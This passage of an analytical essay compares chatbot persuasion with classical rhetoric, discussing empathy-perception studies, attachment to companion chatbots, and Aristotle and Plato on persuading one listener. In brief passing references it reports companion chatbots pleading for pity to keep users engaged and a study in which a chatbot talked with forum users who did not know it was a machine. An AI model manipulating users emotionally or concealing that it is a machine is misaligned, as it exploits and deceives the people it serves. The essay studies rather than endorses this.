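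Participants preferred the AI's advice for its overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, however its author was labelled. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* contrasts this with earlier work, including studies by Yin and colleagues in 2024 and Rubin and colleagues in 2025, that found a bias against text people believed AI had written.

The results conflict less than they seem to. An AI system could write better advice even if a label lowers people's opinion of it, and people may still prefer that advice to worse advice with a more welcome label.

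Many participants in the 2026 experiment may also have overlooked the label, since 31% failed a check on whether they remembered the task. If an AI label lowered attentive readers' ratings by 10 points and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by about 7 points. So inattention could hide a small bias but probably not a large one.

The kind of text may also matter, because advice can be useful whoever wrote it, while the value of sympathy depends partly on whether anyone feels it. The researchers do not list emotional empathy among the AI's advantages, which fits this explanation. An experiment could test it by giving the same person practical advice and words of comfort from one source and changing only the label.

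None of this shows that a label would protect users from a plea. Participants in these experiments judged how good a text was, but people can think poorly of a message and still act on it, as some of Jessie's users did.

### Months of conversation and attachment

A trial in Athens ended within a day, but some users talk to the same chatbot every evening for months. Long contact can make an appeal stronger, because the user comes to care about the chatbot, or weaker, because the user has heard the appeal before. A juror might never learn whether a defendant's tears were real, but a user whose companion chatbot has said thirty times that it cannot bear to be alone has seen it carry on as usual the next morning.

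Psychologists use "attachment" to mean a particular kind of bond, which John Bowlby first described between young children and their caregivers. An attached person wants to be near the other person, turns to them for comfort when frightened, is distressed by separation and feels safer exploring the world because they are there.

Some chatbot users show signs of attachment. Many people who lost access to GPT-4o wrote about grief, and several of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed found it hard to leave their AI companions. But people also grieve when a favourite television series ends, so distress at a loss does not establish attachment. The evidence would be stronger if talking to the chatbot calmed frightened users more than another distraction did, and if those users then coped better with people and problems elsewhere.

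A plea for pity invites the user to give comfort rather than seek it, as the woman did when she kept swearing to her companion that she loved him. Bowlby distinguished caring for someone from being attached to them, though a bond may contain both, as it does between partners. If a user mainly feels responsible for a chatbot, a reminder that it cannot suffer might weaken the chatbot's hold. The same reminder would have less effect on a user who mainly relies on the chatbot for comfort.

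The evidence therefore supports strong bonds in some users, without showing how common they are or whether they work like attachment to a person.

### Private persuasion before chatbots

Aristotle's theory also covered speech addressed to one person. He writes that a single listener is as much a judge as one of many, and gives the example of scolding a man for his conduct. He adds that the word "judge" strictly applies only to those who decide public disputes, which suggests he knew his theory extended beyond the courts.

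In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates asks whether rhetoric is an art of leading the soul by words, both in courts and assemblies and "in private companies" (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914). Phaedrus is surprised, since he has heard only of its use in public.

Plato's Socrates then says that a real art of speaking requires the speaker to classify souls and speeches, learn which kind of speech persuades which kind of soul and why, and recognise each kind of person in real life. The speaker must also know when to be silent, when to be brief and when to speak pitifully. Phaedrus remarks that this seems a great task. People now fear that chatbots will persuade in much this way, but Socrates also wanted the speaker to know the truth.

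Later forms of private persuasion shared other features with a chatbot conversation. People read letters alone, and a begging letter could arouse pity with no opponent there to answer it. A priest in the confessional listened to one person at a time, often heard the same people for years, and adapted his warnings to what each had confessed. Radio speakers reached millions of people in their own homes, but they had to say the same thing to everyone and could not hear the replies.

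Socrates complained that written words stay the same whatever a reader asks and whoever the reader is. A chatbot's writing can respond to the reader, which removes much of the contrast between a book and a speaker. Private letters could also respond, but slowly, and somebody had to write each one.

Chatbots are still new mostly in the labor they save and the control they give companies. Tailoring a speech to one listener used to take a person's time, so only a few people received that much attention from a persuader. An LLM can do it in millions of conversations at once, and one company can change how it speaks in all of them overnight, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o, which no priest or letter-writer could do. Unlike a broadcast, these conversations differ for every user, so critics have no common text to object to.

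Chatbot users also help create the speaker, which audiences have rarely done. Hinton argues that a user who tells a chatbot what character to adopt creates the speaker together with the company that made it. He cites Michelle Huang, who trained a language model on her childhood diaries and talked to it, so that she was the audience and, in a sense, the author of both sides of the conversation.

Rhetoricians disagree about whether such exchanges belong to their subject. Hinton quotes a 2021 argument by Emily Bender and colleagues that a language model's output is not communication, because the model has no intention to communicate and no idea of its reader's state of mind. Hinton replies that this makes the conclusion true by definition. It would also mean that people who unknowingly talk to a machine, as members of r/changemyview did for four months, only seem to be communicating, though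 the experience is exactly the same as talking to a person.

Other rhetoricians study the listener a text implies, which Edwin Black called its "second persona". Critics used to work out this listener from the words of a speech, but an AI system can now construct one from a user's data. Jurors knew that a speaker was addressing everyone in the room, whereas chatbot users may not know what kind of person a message assumes them to be because, as Hinton notes, the details stay hidden.

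### The people in the experiments

Most of the evidence about chatbots comes from study participants rather than ordinary users. They are often online workers paid to talk to a chatbot once, on a subject that a researcher or a computer has chosen. Athenian jurors were also paid to listen to other people's business. Unlike those jurors, the participants hear no opponent, have no fellow listeners to watch, and usually make judgments that have no consequences.

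Unlike ordinary users, participants in experiments have no reason of their own to start the conversation. In the study by Moore and colleagues, for example, the participants who discussed set topics with GPT-5 considered claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" for four turns, with a limit of ten minutes, and rated their belief after every message. Users at home never have to rate their beliefs, and doing so may make people more critical than usual or more anxious to look consistent.

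It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Participants with little at stake may give up an opinion easily, which would exaggerate a chatbot's influence. But they also have no bond with the chatbot that an appeal to pity could draw on, which would make such an appeal look weaker than it is. People's reactions vary between countries, so even a large sample from one country may mislead.

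A frightening message may also have much less effect in a study than at home, because someone who has signed a consent form can reasonably assume that the researchers will not let anything bad happen.
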